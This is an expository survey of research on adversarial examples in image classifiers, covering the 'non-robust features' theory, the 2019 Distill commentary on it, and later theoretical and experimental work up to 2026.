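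The researchers repeated the experiment with a budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broad ones. Accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with the fixed rule, compared with 96.6% for the original images.

The fixed rule gives each image the label of the next class in numbered order, so every dog in CIFAR-10 is labeled "frog" and every cat "deer". This rule gives lower accuracy than random targets, but it is the stronger test because it prevents robust features from helping the network, and random targets do not.

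In the cats and dogs example, with random targets, neither the ears nor the texture has any correlation with the new labels before the attack. The attack can then push the ear feature up to 0.1 towards the new label, which creates a correlation of 0.1. This correlation is weak but has the right sign, so a network could learn from it which ears belong to cats and classify 90% of unaltered pictures correctly without using any fragile pattern.

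With only two classes, the fixed rule labels every cat "dog" and every dog "cat". The attack can raise the correlation between the ears and the new labels only from −0.8 to −0.7, so a network that relies on the ears will learn them backwards and get only 10% of unaltered pictures right. The attack can raise the correlation for the texture from −0.9 to 1.1, so a network that relies on the texture will learn it the right way round and get 95% right. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) later used a similar example to explain the choice of a fixed rule.

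With ten classes, the separation is less clean. Five of the six animal classes in CIFAR-10 receive the label of another animal, so a robust feature that distinguishes animals from vehicles still usually indicates the correct group. This feature could help the network narrow down the options, but not distinguish a dog from a frog.

Ilyas and colleagues also built both datasets with an adversarially trained network instead of the ordinary one. Small perturbations seldom change such a network's answer, so perturbations made with it should add few fragile patterns to the images. With the fixed rule, the new network classified only 5.8% of the test images correctly. It gave the next class in the list for 65.5% of them, so it had learned to link the robust features of each class to the next class's label, such as those of dogs to "frog". When the perturbations came from an ordinary network, the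 new network gave the correct class for 43.7% and the next class for 16.2%, so it had relied more on the fragile patterns than on the visible ones, which would have led it to the next class.

With random targets, training on the dataset built from the adversarially trained network gave an accuracy of 25.2%. This is well above guessing, even though the images should contain few fragile patterns, which suggests that robust features helped in the way the fixed rule prevents.

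The researchers also tested the new networks on CIFAR-10.1, a later set of images collected to check whether models had become too closely adapted to the original test set. The networks trained with the fixed rule scored 44% and those trained with random targets scored 55%, so the results do not depend on the original test set alone.

This is strong evidence that at least some adversarial perturbations contain patterns that predict the label of new photographs. It also counts against overfitting as a complete explanation, because a pattern that a network picked up from accidents of its training images would not help a second network classify new ones. However, the 43.7% accuracy does not measure how much an ordinary network relies on fragile patterns, because the second network learned from images whose visible contents contradicted their labels. The result also does not show whether every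 adversarial perturbation contains such patterns.

### Why the same perturbation fools different networks

The theory offers a simple explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If fragile patterns are part of the data, networks trained on the same kind of data will tend to learn the same ones, so a perturbation that reverses a pattern for one network also reverses it for the others. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. The theory fits this result because both halves contain the same patterns.

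Ilyas and colleagues predicted from this that adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50 should more often fool designs that are better at learning the patterns a ResNet-50 uses. They trained five designs (VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50 itself) on the images relabelled by the fixed rule. They used each design's accuracy on clean test images, which ranged from about 25% to 50%, to measure how well it had learned the patterns. They also trained each design on the original images and attacked it with examples made for a ResNet-50. The attacks succeeded between about 60% and 100% of the time, and more often against the designs that had learned more from the relabelled images. This was also true when an attack counted as successful only if it produced the intended wrong label.

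The comparison covers only five designs, and one of them, ResNet-50, is the source of the attacks. Designs that generally resemble ResNet-50 might also score higher on both measures for reasons that aren't specific to fragile patterns. Still, the explanation accounts for more of the evidence than the 2014 idea that all networks resemble a linear classifier, and it also explains the shared mistakes that Goodfellow cited in favour of linearity.

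### Two normal distributions

To study the idea exactly, Ilyas and colleagues analysed an artificial task that extends an earlier model by Tsipras and colleagues. The two classes are equally common, and the inputs of class y follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. Maximum-likelihood training estimates μ and Σ correctly and gives a linear classifier that outputs the sign of x·(Σ⁻¹μ). If the coordinates are independent, each coordinate's weight is its mean divided by its variance.

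Suppose the data have two coordinates, with means of 5 and 1 and variances of 25 and 0.25. The classifier's weights are 5/25 = 0.2 and 1/0.25 = 4, and it is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1 does best by moving the input almost entirely along the second coordinate, which lowers accuracy to 67.2%.

The size of this step depends on which distance we use. The attacker's distance, the L2 norm, treats both coordinates alike. The natural distance for normally distributed data, the Mahalanobis distance, is measured in standard deviations. A step of 1 is 0.2 standard deviations along the first coordinate but 2 along the second.

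The first theorem in the paper attributes vulnerability to this mismatch. In place of a fixed budget, it makes the attacker pay a price C for the squared size of the perturbation. If the variances in the d directions are σ₁ to σ_d, the attack raises the average loss by

(Cσ₁/(Cσ₁ − 1))² + … + (Cσ_d/(Cσ_d − 1))² − d.

The published statement leaves the size unsquared, but the size must be squared for the proof to work. With C = 8 and variances of 25 and 0.25, the increase is 3.01. If the same total variance were split evenly, at 12.625 in each direction, the increase would be 0.04. An even split always gives the smallest increase for a given total variance, because the data's measure of distance then matches the attacker's.

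Ilyas and colleagues write that the mismatch "corresponds precisely to the existence of non-robust features". The formula does not quite support this, because it does not contain the means. A coordinate with a tiny variance and the same mean in both classes would increase the loss under attack, even though it would be useless for telling the classes apart and the classifier would give it zero weight. This can happen because the loss in the theorem measures how well the model describes the inputs, not how often it mislabels them.

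The second theorem describes adversarial training, for a slightly simplified attacker whose budget applies on average over the inputs. The model still learns the correct means, but it overestimates the variances. With independent coordinates, it replaces each true variance σ with

σ/2 + 1/λ + √(σ/λ + σ²/4),

where λ becomes smaller as the attacker's budget grows. With a budget of 1 in the example, the variance of 25 becomes 27.7, and the variance of 0.25 becomes 2.14. The model treats the second coordinate as almost nine times as noisy as it really is, and the weight on it falls from 4 to 0.47. The weight on the first coordinate hardly changes. The resulting classifier is right 92.9% of the time on unaltered inputs and 82.4% under the L2 attack with a budget of 1. It has become more robust by giving up much of the information in a useful coordinate.

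A third theorem is that, in the worst case over possible means, the weights of the robust classifier align more closely with the line that joins the two class means. In the example, the angle between the weights and this line falls from 76 to 58 degrees.

Tanay and Griffin used this same deviation angle to measure boundary tilting, and they blamed large angles on overfitting. This example has no overfitting, because the classifier is derived from the true distribution. A classifier whose weights point along the line between the means is only 85.1% accurate, so tilting the boundary raises accuracy by more than 13 percentage points. A tilted boundary can therefore indicate that the classifier uses a real pattern with low variance.

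Robustness reduces accuracy in this model, but Ilyas and colleagues also describe a similar task in which it does not. In that task, one feature alone separates the two classes perfectly, with a wide margin. A second, fragile feature also predicts the label, so ordinary training produces an accurate classifier that relies on it and is easy to fool. Adversarial training produces a classifier that does not use the fragile feature and is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The existence of useful non-robust features therefore does not prove that a robust model must be less accurate.

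### What the paper claims and what its title says

The theory can account for some of the earlier findings. It may explain the errors that Ford and colleagues measured under random noise, since noise should disturb fragile patterns more than robust ones. Schmidt and colleagues had proved that in one artificial task, a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows with the square root of the dimension. Under the theory, we should expect this kind of difference, because a network that ignores fragile patterns gets less information from each image.

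Ilyas and colleagues make stronger claims in some passages than in others about how much of the vulnerability their theory explains. They write in the abstract that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed to the presence of *non-robust features*", but in a footnote in the NeurIPS version they write that their findings "do not preclude the possibility of adversarial vulnerability also arising from other phenomena". This footnote cannot have been in the original version from May, because it cites a comment from August 2019, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, in which Nakkiran (2019) reported adversarial examples that do not come from patterns in the data. The preprint also concluded that adversarial examples "arise from" features of the data, which became "can arise from" in the NeurIPS version.

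According to the footnote, the existence of useful non-robust features is also enough to show that models will remain vulnerable unless training explicitly stops them from using those features. But that conclusion also depends on models learning these features. The experiments support this for the networks tested, but Engstrom and colleagues accept that some designs might not learn them.

The title is broader than the experiments support. "Not Bugs" rules out flaws of the trained model as a cause, and the unqualified "Adversarial Examples" seems to cover all of them. The experiments show that standard attacks on ordinary image classifiers produce perturbations containing patterns that help to classify new images. This refutes the idea that adversarial examples are only bugs, but it does not show that none of them are. Engstrom and colleagues later wrote that they had not intended to claim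 that none are bugs.

Researchers have since questioned both claims in the paper's title. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether non-robust features are useful enough to count as real ones, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that the theory leaves out adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features.

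## The Distill discussion, August 2019

Three months after the MIT paper appeared, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on it, with replies from the paper's authors. The editors, Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert, called the format an experiment. They invited some people who were already working on the results and others who knew the subject well.

Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the commenters reproduced many of the experiments and that no attempt failed, so the discussion was about what the results meant. Their success was reassuring because results in this field often fail to replicate. Researchers have to attack their own defences, and a weak attack makes almost any network look robust. Nakkiran and another commenter, Gabriel Goh, were sceptical at first, but each wrote his own code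 for the experiment with mislabelled images and got the effect. Nakkiran also trained networks on the robust dataset that the MIT group had released and found them somewhat robust.

### Two worlds

The MIT authors had described two possible worlds to Nakkiran, and much of the discussion uses these terms. In World 1, adversarial examples are bugs. The network is sensitive to directions unrelated to the classes, and it behaves badly along them because no natural image ever tested it there. In World 2, adversarial examples exploit directions that help to classify real images, so a perturbation that makes the network classify a dog as a cat uses features that help it recognize real cats.

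Engstrom and colleagues (the MIT authors) point out in their replies that World 1 would be good news, because better training might then be enough to remove adversarial examples. But in World 1 the network trained on mislabelled images would have failed on ordinary photographs. It did not fail, so at least some perturbations belong to World 2.

The framing makes it sound as if only one of the worlds can be real. Nakkiran argued that we live in both.

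### Attacks built not to transfer

Nakkiran suspected that PGD perturbations combine real patterns of the target class with changes that exploit peculiarities of the attacked network. For example, planes usually appear against a blue sky, so an attack that pushes a picture of a dog towards "plane" may well make it bluer. He wanted an attack that exploited only the network's peculiarities.

He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the target, f, and ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. His attack looks for a perturbation that lowers

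L(f, x + δ, target class) + average over the ten networks fᵢ of L(fᵢ, x + δ, correct class).

The first term is small when the attacked network predicts the target class, and the second is small when the other ten networks still predict the correct class. A perturbation that adds a pattern all the networks have learned would raise the second term, so the attack avoids such patterns.

He then tested whether the altered images fooled a newly trained network not used in the attack. He also repeated the fixed-rule experiment, which perturbs every image towards the next class in the list and relabels it as that class. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the relabelled images classified ordinary test images correctly, and how often it assigned them to the next class.

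| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | After training on the altered images: true class | After training on the altered images: next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attack fooled its target network almost every time but rarely fooled other networks. A network trained on the resulting images learned to label dogs "frog", as a person would if taught from the same images.

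The 2.5% does not quite prove that the perturbations contain no useful patterns. Under the fixed rule, everything visible in an image points to the wrong class, which could outweigh a few faint useful patterns. Random target classes give a cleaner test because the visible content then neither helps nor misleads. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reported that test in 2026, and the results supported Nakkiran's conclusion. Training on non-transferring examples gave 11.3% accuracy, barely better than guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD examples.

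His PGD results raise a problem for one reply from Engstrom and colleagues, who argued that if PGD added only a slight trace of useful patterns, the new network would have relied mainly on the visible ones. The fragile patterns clearly dominated in their own experiment, but the visible ones did in Nakkiran's L∞ replication, by 40.4% to 23.7%. In his L2 replication the fragile patterns came out narrowly ahead, but with a budget of 2.5, five times the one in the MIT paper. He also used a smaller network and 10 attack steps instead of the MIT group's 100. Which patterns dominate seems to depend on choices like these, but the network learns something from the fragile ones in either case, since even 23.7% is well above guessing and the visible contents of every image were misleading.

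Nakkiran concluded that standard PGD finds features but that "bugs are abundant as well". The 98.6% success rate supports the second claim, since it means that nearly every image he attacked had a bug of this kind within the budget. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates how often an ordinary attack uses such bugs by checking how much each altered image changes the answers of four other networks of the same design. When each pixel could change by only one level out of 255, 64.3% of the successful PGD attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network hardly affected the other four. At the usual budget of 8 levels, the figure was 0.2%. Nakkiran's claim that standard PGD finds features is therefore right for the budgets that most papers use but wrong for very small ones.

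Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the experiment, which fit their claim that adversarial examples transfer because networks learn the same fragile patterns. The experiment's examples did not transfer, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. When the team added the new dataset to their plot of transfer against learning, it fell on the existing trend line.

Nakkiran also noticed that the original experiment implies an attack on training data. Suppose someone alters every picture of a dog slightly towards "frog" but keeps the correct label, "dog". A network trained on these pictures should learn to associate the fragile patterns of frogs with the label "dog", and so label real frogs as dogs. This differs from the fixed-rule experiment only in the names of the classes, so the MIT figure applies here too. With changes of at most 0.5 in L2 norm and no false labels, the network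 would give the shifted label for 43.7% of test images.

### Vulnerability from wrong labels alone

The non-transferring attack shows that bugs exist in networks trained on photographs, but photographs also contain fragile patterns. Nakkiran therefore designed a task without such patterns. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and either all black (every pixel −1) or all white (every pixel +1), apart from random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel. One label in ten is wrong. A classifier that uses the sign of the pixel sum withstands any L∞ perturbation of up to 0.9.

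He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the labels, so it had memorised nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data and became fragile later, as it fitted the wrong labels.

A white image labelled "black" differs from its correctly labelled neighbours only in its pixel noise, so to fit that label, the network's output has to change sharply over a very short distance. This is probably why the network is fragile. The effect requires both pixel noise and label noise. Tanay and Griffin had made a linear classifier fragile in much the same way, by training it to memorise noise images in their own black-and-white task, and Nakkiran's result extends the point to a deep network.

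Engstrom and colleagues accepted that overfitting causes the vulnerability in the squares task. They also concluded that the training method alone does not cause it, because the same kind of network trained in the same way stays robust when there are no wrong labels to memorise. The task does not show how much of the vulnerability of ordinary image classifiers comes from overfitting, since CIFAR-10 does not have one wrong label in ten and its classes are much harder to separate than black and white.

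### Did visible patterns leak into the relabelled images?

When the MIT group chose target classes at random, the new network could have learned partly from robust features such as ear shape. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much of the network's accuracy could come from these features.

He started with a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to be robust, which computes ten scores for each image, one per class. Because the scores are linear, he could calculate exactly how far a perturbation of L2 norm 0.25 can move them and confirm that they count as robust. He then trained a new linear classifier on the mislabelled images, using only these ten scores as input. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 23.5% after training on the random-target set and 6.81% after training on the fixed-rule set.

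Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so robust features do leak into the data when the targets are random. When the targets follow the fixed rule, those features push the classifier towards wrong answers, as the MIT group intended.

Goh describes these results as 23.5% "out of 88%" and 6.81% "out of 44%". The 44% matches the MIT table, where the fixed-rule network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10. The 88% appears to come from the wrong column of that table, which gives 87.9% for random targets on Restricted ImageNet and 63.3% on CIFAR-10. Correcting the figure raises the apparent leak from 27% to 37% of the total. After the 10% expected from guessing is subtracted from both numbers, robust features account for 13.5 of 53.3 points, or about a quarter.

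That is a minimum, because a deep network could extract more from robust features than ten linear scores can. His two figures are close to the 25.2% and 5.8% that Ilyas and colleagues got by a quite different method, making the perturbations with an adversarially trained network. The revised MIT paper cites his comment and calls the amount "small", which understates a lower bound of this size.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that possible leakage was one of their main reasons for designing the fixed rule. Goh agreed that the fixed-rule result stands and thought it plausible that fragile patterns produce most of its accuracy. The fixed rule's 43.7% is therefore better evidence for the theory than the higher 63.3%.

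### Learning from another network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% accuracy on the test images. He then had this network label all 50,000 training images and removed every image it labeled correctly. That left 18,768 unaltered photographs, each with the network's wrong label. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

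He explained the MIT result as distillation. A trained network chose the wrong labels, so they contain information about what that network had learned. On this reading, the result is another case of a second network learning part of what the first had learned by training on its errors.

Wallace took the idea further with two datasets that share only their format. A network trained on MNIST digits assigned a digit to every picture in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A second network, trained only on the clothing images with these labels, classified real digits with 91.04% accuracy. When he rescaled the brightness and contrast of the clothing images to match MNIST, accuracy rose to 94.5%.

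Engstrom and colleagues answered that this is their own hypothesis in different words. Their experiments also worked when the second network had a different design from the first, so it cannot have copied the weights. It can copy the features that the first network uses, but those would help on new photographs only if they were real patterns in the data. They suggested that Wallace's half-trained network had linked green backgrounds with frogs and so labelled a horse on grass a "frog". A network that learns the same link from this mistake will label some real frogs correctly.

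They had a second argument against the idea that a network can be recovered from any large enough set of its own outputs. The labels on Nakkiran's non-transferring images match the attacked network's outputs 98.6% of the time, close to the 99.6% for PGD images. Yet training on Nakkiran's images does not reproduce that network's behaviour on ordinary photographs, while training on PGD images does. Distillation alone cannot explain this difference.

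The two experiments also differ in where the second network gets its information. Wallace's photographs are unaltered, so everything the second network learns about the first has to come from the choice of labels. Under the fixed rule, the label depends only on the true class and contains no information about any network, so whatever helps the second network must be in the perturbation. Wallace's result shows that a network can learn something true from wrong labels, which is surprising, but it does not account for the MIT result.

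One of his smaller examples raises a harder problem for the features account. He scattered 32 points at random in a square, gave each a random label, and trained a small network to fit them all. He then made adversarial examples by moving the points by up to 0.12 per coordinate, labelled these with the first network's wrong predictions, and trained a second network on them. The second network classified 23 of the original 32 points correctly. Because the original labels followed no pattern, this result shows that adversarial examples can pass on what a network has memorised as well as real patterns it has learned.

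Wallace's experiment does not refute the MIT paper, because it tested the second network on the points that the first had memorised, while the MIT group used new photographs. No classifier could do better than chance on new points with random labels. But the experiment does show that learning from adversarial examples is not enough to establish World 2, and that the crucial evidence is the accuracy on new images. Distillation describes how the second network gets its information, and the theory of non-robust features describes what that information is about, so the two conflict only if one of them is supposed to be the whole explanation.

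### What counts as a feature

Two commenters objected to the paper's definition of a useful, non-robust feature, which is any function of the image that correlates with the label until an attacker reverses the correlation. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features among linear functions that separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. None of the main directions of variation in the images qualified, because the fragile ones were nearly useless. He could build such a feature by combining many weak, fragile directions, which is close to what the MIT group had in mind. (If 25 uncorrelated patterns each have a correlation of 0.1 with the label, their sum has a correlation of 0.5.) But he could also build one by mixing a robust, useful direction with a fragile, useless one, and the definition does not distinguish between the two constructions.

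Nakkiran went further and called the definition "vacuous". For any robust feature f, we can define a second function that equals f on every image that can occur in the data but takes the opposite value on slightly altered images that never occur. The two functions predict the label equally well, but an attacker can reverse the second with a tiny change to the image. Almost any dataset, including the black and white squares, has non-robust features in this sense, so we learn nothing about a dataset by finding that it has them.

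Engstrom and colleagues replied, as in the revised paper, that their framework allows Goh's mixed feature but their experiments rule it out. The same reasoning works against Nakkiran's artificial function, because with that function, a network trained on the fixed-rule images could learn only to match the visible pattern to the wrong label.

This reply successfully defends the finding, but "non-robust feature" is still defined only by a test of whether a new network can learn from the perturbations and then classify real images. Nobody in the discussion offered a definition that identifies the same cases before the test is run, and Goh listed finding one as an open problem.

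Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks objected that the theory was too narrow. Researchers who study how models cope with changed conditions already held that models fail because they rely on superficial statistics, meaning patterns that predict the label in the training data but may not hold outside it. Gilmer and Hendrycks saw non-robust features as a special case of such patterns. They gave the example of networks trained and tested on photographs put through an extreme filter that left only the finest detail. The filtered pictures look plain grey to people, but the networks still chose the right one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes about half the time.

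This supports the MIT theory because it reveals predictive patterns that people cannot see, and it does so without an attack or an adversarially trained network. It does not show that networks trained on normal photographs rely on those patterns, or that attacks change them.

Their other example was adversarial training, which made a network better at withstanding fine-grained disturbances but worse at withstanding broad, smooth ones. Accuracy on images with simulated fog fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. Gilmer and Hendrycks concluded that such a network has only switched to relying on different superficial statistics and is not robust in general. They wanted researchers to stop concentrating on tiny perturbations and to build harder, more varied tests.

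Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small perturbations are a very small part of what a model should withstand. They added that most researchers had seen sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would lack, rather than as a sign of useful patterns. In the MIT experiments, a "robust feature" is a pattern that survives small changes in a chosen norm, and the fog result suggests that fog could still destroy it.

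The sixth comment, Nakano's *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer* (2019), had little to do with why adversarial examples exist. Nakano found that adversarial training lets a ResNet convincingly repaint one picture in the style of another, which ordinary ResNets do badly.

### What the authors had not meant to claim

By the end, nobody disputed that both kinds of adversarial example exist. Engstrom and colleagues wrote that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, and they cited earlier proofs that overfitting and concentration of measure can produce them. They also said they had not claimed that adversarial examples are purely a result of the dataset. The data may contain useful but fragile patterns that only some network designs can learn.

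Ilyas and colleagues still maintained that fixing bugs will not be enough, because a network without bugs could still rely on fragile patterns. This follows from the fixed-rule experiment, and Nakkiran's results do not contradict it. They also argued that no standard ingredient of training, such as gradient descent or the ResNet design, can fully explain the vulnerability, since networks with all these ingredients became fairly robust when trained on the robust dataset. That argument counts against the claim that an ingredient causes vulnerability whatever the data. An ingredient could still make networks more vulnerable when they are trained on ordinary photographs, which contain the fragile patterns.

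These clarifications are easy to miss because the paper kept its title. A change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to fool Nakkiran's network, even though it had learned from plain black and white squares that contained no fragile patterns. A student who knows only the title would expect such a network to be safe.

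## Later tests, and causes inside the network, 2020 to 2026

The 2019 experiments tested fragile patterns only on networks trained with labelled images. In 2023, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reported results for networks trained without labels. It started from an analogy with backdoors, which are meaningless marks that someone plants in training images so that a network links them to a class. A backdoor mark predicts the label very well, so a pattern can predict the label without being informative about cats or trucks.

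### Fragile patterns under other kinds of training

The researchers compared ordinary training with three methods that use no labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar lists of numbers to two altered copies of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. After each kind of training, the researchers froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its internal numbers. The classifier's accuracy measures how much useful information the network learned.

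The researchers followed the recipes of Ilyas and colleagues to make a robust and a non-robust version of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They scored each version under each training method by dividing the accuracy after training on the altered images by the accuracy after training on the originals. With contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, the robust images scored 0.791 and the non-robust ones 0.433. The lowest score for the non-robust CIFAR-10 images under any method was 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust images scored 0.645 when trained with labels, 0.141 with a diffusion model and 0.074 with contrastive learning. The researchers concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

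However, the comparison favours the robust images, because the recipe set no limit on how much they could change. The non-robust images could move only 0.5 in L2 norm, so they look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. A change of that size, spread over 3,072 pixel values, adds about 0.00008 to the average squared error. A network that learns by filling in missing pixels can therefore ignore the change with almost no increase in error, no matter how well the change predicts the class.

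Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They made fragile patterns by attacking networks trained without labels, starting from random noise so that no photograph competed with the patterns. Patterns from a contrastive network gave a new contrastive network 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same patterns gave only 18.7% with labelled training, 13.7% with a diffusion model, and 10.1% with masked modelling, which is no better than guessing. Patterns from a diffusion model gave 31.1% with another diffusion model and 14% to 18% with the other methods.

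Transfer showed the same pattern, with adversarial examples passing easily between three different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of one design trained in different ways. An attack on the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while an attack on classification itself lowered it to 0.8%. The separation is partial, because a simplified version of the contrastive attack lowered accuracy to 33.2%.

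These results narrow the features claim without refuting it. A pattern that helps to label new photographs is a real correlation in the data, whichever training method picks it up. But in this account the vulnerability depends on both the data and the training method. The paper's title also implies a stricter standard for "real" than the MIT group used.

The paper also retested the robust dataset with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. A network trained on it with labels kept 18.9% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured with PGD. A similar network trained without random flips and crops kept only 8.2%. In a harder test, which allowed L∞ changes of up to 4/255, networks trained on another robust dataset kept 3.5% with labels, 2.7% with masked modelling and 0.2% with contrastive learning. The researchers reasonably concluded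 that the data are not the only source of vulnerability.

### Why a network can learn from mislabelled images

Nobody had proved why training on perturbed, mislabelled images should work at all. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave a proof for a network with one hidden layer and two classes, whose training images are nearly at right angles to one another. They relied on a theorem that Frei and colleagues published in 2023. After long training on such images, the network's answer for an image z is the sign of

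λ₁y₁(x₁·z) + … + λ_N y_N(x_N·z),

where x₁ to x_N are the training images, y₁ to y_N are their labels (+1 or −1) and the λs are positive weights. In effect, each training image votes for its own label, with more force the more z resembles it.

The most damaging perturbation therefore points along the sum of all the λyx terms, or in the opposite direction. It is a faint blend of the whole training set, with one class added and the other subtracted. It can look like noise because so many images overlap in it.

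Let v be that direction, scaled to length 1. Perturbing an image x towards a target label t (again +1 or −1) gives x + tεv. When a second network trains on this image with the label t, the image's contribution to the sum is

t·(x + tεv) = t·x + εv,

because t² = 1. The εv terms are the same for every image and add up. If the targets are random, the t·x terms largely cancel. The second network ends up with nearly the same boundary as the first, except near inputs that closely resemble a few training images and share little with the rest.

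In experiments on CIFAR-10, Kumano and colleagues got 77.1% accuracy with random targets and 42.8% with the fixed rule. The corresponding figures in 2019 were 63.3% and 43.7%. Perturbations that changed only a few pixels still gave 54.9% with random targets. The guarantee assumes random targets, so it doesn't cover the stronger fixed-rule experiment. It also requires perturbations much smaller than those commonly used.

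The same three researchers removed several of these restrictions later that year in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024). They allow any data and an ordinary gradient attack, and again find that each perturbation is a weighted sum of the training images, plus a small remainder. However, their result requires a very wide hidden layer, with a width that grows at least with the square of the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 that is on the order of nine million units, although about 100 were enough in their tests on artificial data. The guarantee also covers only inputs for which two simplified formulas, one for each network, agree on the class.

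Both proofs compare the second network's outputs with the first network's, not with the correct labels. In one of the artificial tests in the earlier paper, the original training set was random noise with random labels. A second network, trained only on fresh noise with perturbations added, classified the original set almost perfectly. As in Wallace's example with random points, the perturbations passed on what the first network had memorised. The theory explains how information about the training set gets into a perturbation, but it doesn't show whether that information holds for new photographs.

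*Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves that, for a two-layer network with random weights, a linear classifier can sort the adversarial perturbations by their labels. A second network could therefore fit the labels of a perturbed dataset even if the attacked network had learned nothing about images.

### Untrained networks

Such a network is vulnerable before it has seen any data. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this for networks of rectifiers with random weights, a fixed number of layers, and layers that each have far fewer units than the one before. Take any input x with d numbers. With a probability that approaches 1 as d grows, following the gradient for a distance of about

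‖x‖/√d

changes the sign of the network's output. (The statement hides constants and logarithmic factors.) For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is 55, so the distance is on the order of 2% of the image's norm.

The proof compares the size of the output with its slope. If x has norm √d and the starting weights have the usual scale, the output is about 1. Daniely and Schacham show that the gradient's norm stays above a fixed constant everywhere near x. An output of about 1 that falls at a rate of about 1 reaches zero after a distance of about 1, which is tiny compared with √d.

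This extends the 2014 dot-product argument to deep networks, and later work made the connection explicit. Bubeck and colleagues proved the result for general two-layer networks in 2021. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) then dropped the requirement that layers shrink and attributed the vulnerability to random networks computing functions "very close to linear".

These theorems covered only fully connected networks, but most image classifiers are convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) extended the result to convolutional networks with a short argument about rotations. Suppose the first layer's weights are random with no preferred direction, and reversing the sign of an input always reverses the sign of the output.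 Then half of all the rotated versions of an input get a positive output and half get a negative one. By concentration of measure, almost every rotated version is close to both halves. Because the weights have no preferred direction, the original input is as typical as any of its rotations, so it is probably also close to an input with the opposite output.

The 2018 theorems used the same geometric fact but required inputs that spread widely through the space. Here the spread comes from the random weights, so the result holds for any input. In this version only the first layer has to be random, and the later layers can be anything chosen independently of it. Daniely's proof for rectifiers, which lack the sign symmetry, requires every layer to be random.

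For networks of realistic size, the guaranteed distances are far larger than real attacks need. For a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, Daniely's formula gives a 95% chance that an adversarial example lies within a distance of about 20% of the input's norm.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, lowered the bound on the distance to an adversarial example for convolutional networks to the order of ‖x‖/√d and showed that a single gradient step is enough to find one. They describe this distance as essentially the smallest possible, because changing the sign of even one random linear unit requires a perturbation that large. Their proof covers smooth versions of the rectifier but not the rectifier itself.

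Daniely and Schacham stress that their theorem applies even to tasks for which a robust classifier exists, and human vision suggests that image recognition is such a task. They also ran a small test on networks of two to eight layers, trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They scaled the digits to a norm of 28, so that ‖x‖/√d is 1. For most of the 1,000 digits they tested, they found an adversarial example a few units away.

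The match is suggestive, but the starting point does not decide the outcome, because adversarial training also starts from random weights and produces much more robust networks. Random weights also cannot explain transfer. The gradients of two networks with independent random weights are almost at right angles in a high-dimensional space, so a perturbation made for one should hardly affect the other. Training must therefore create whatever similarity lets perturbations transfer between networks. The theorems support linearity as the reason a network starts out fragile, but they do not explain why it stays fragile after ordinary training.

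### How ordinary training keeps a network fragile

Training can leave part of a network's random starting weights unchanged. Each update adds multiples of the training images to the weights of a first-layer unit. If all the images lie in a flat subspace, for example because the border pixels are always black, the weights never change in directions perpendicular to it. These leftover weights have no effect on ordinary images, but an attacker can exploit them by altering the border pixels. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies this case. The effect is a kind of boundary tilting, but it comes from the starting weights, whereas Tanay and Griffin attributed tilting to overfitting.

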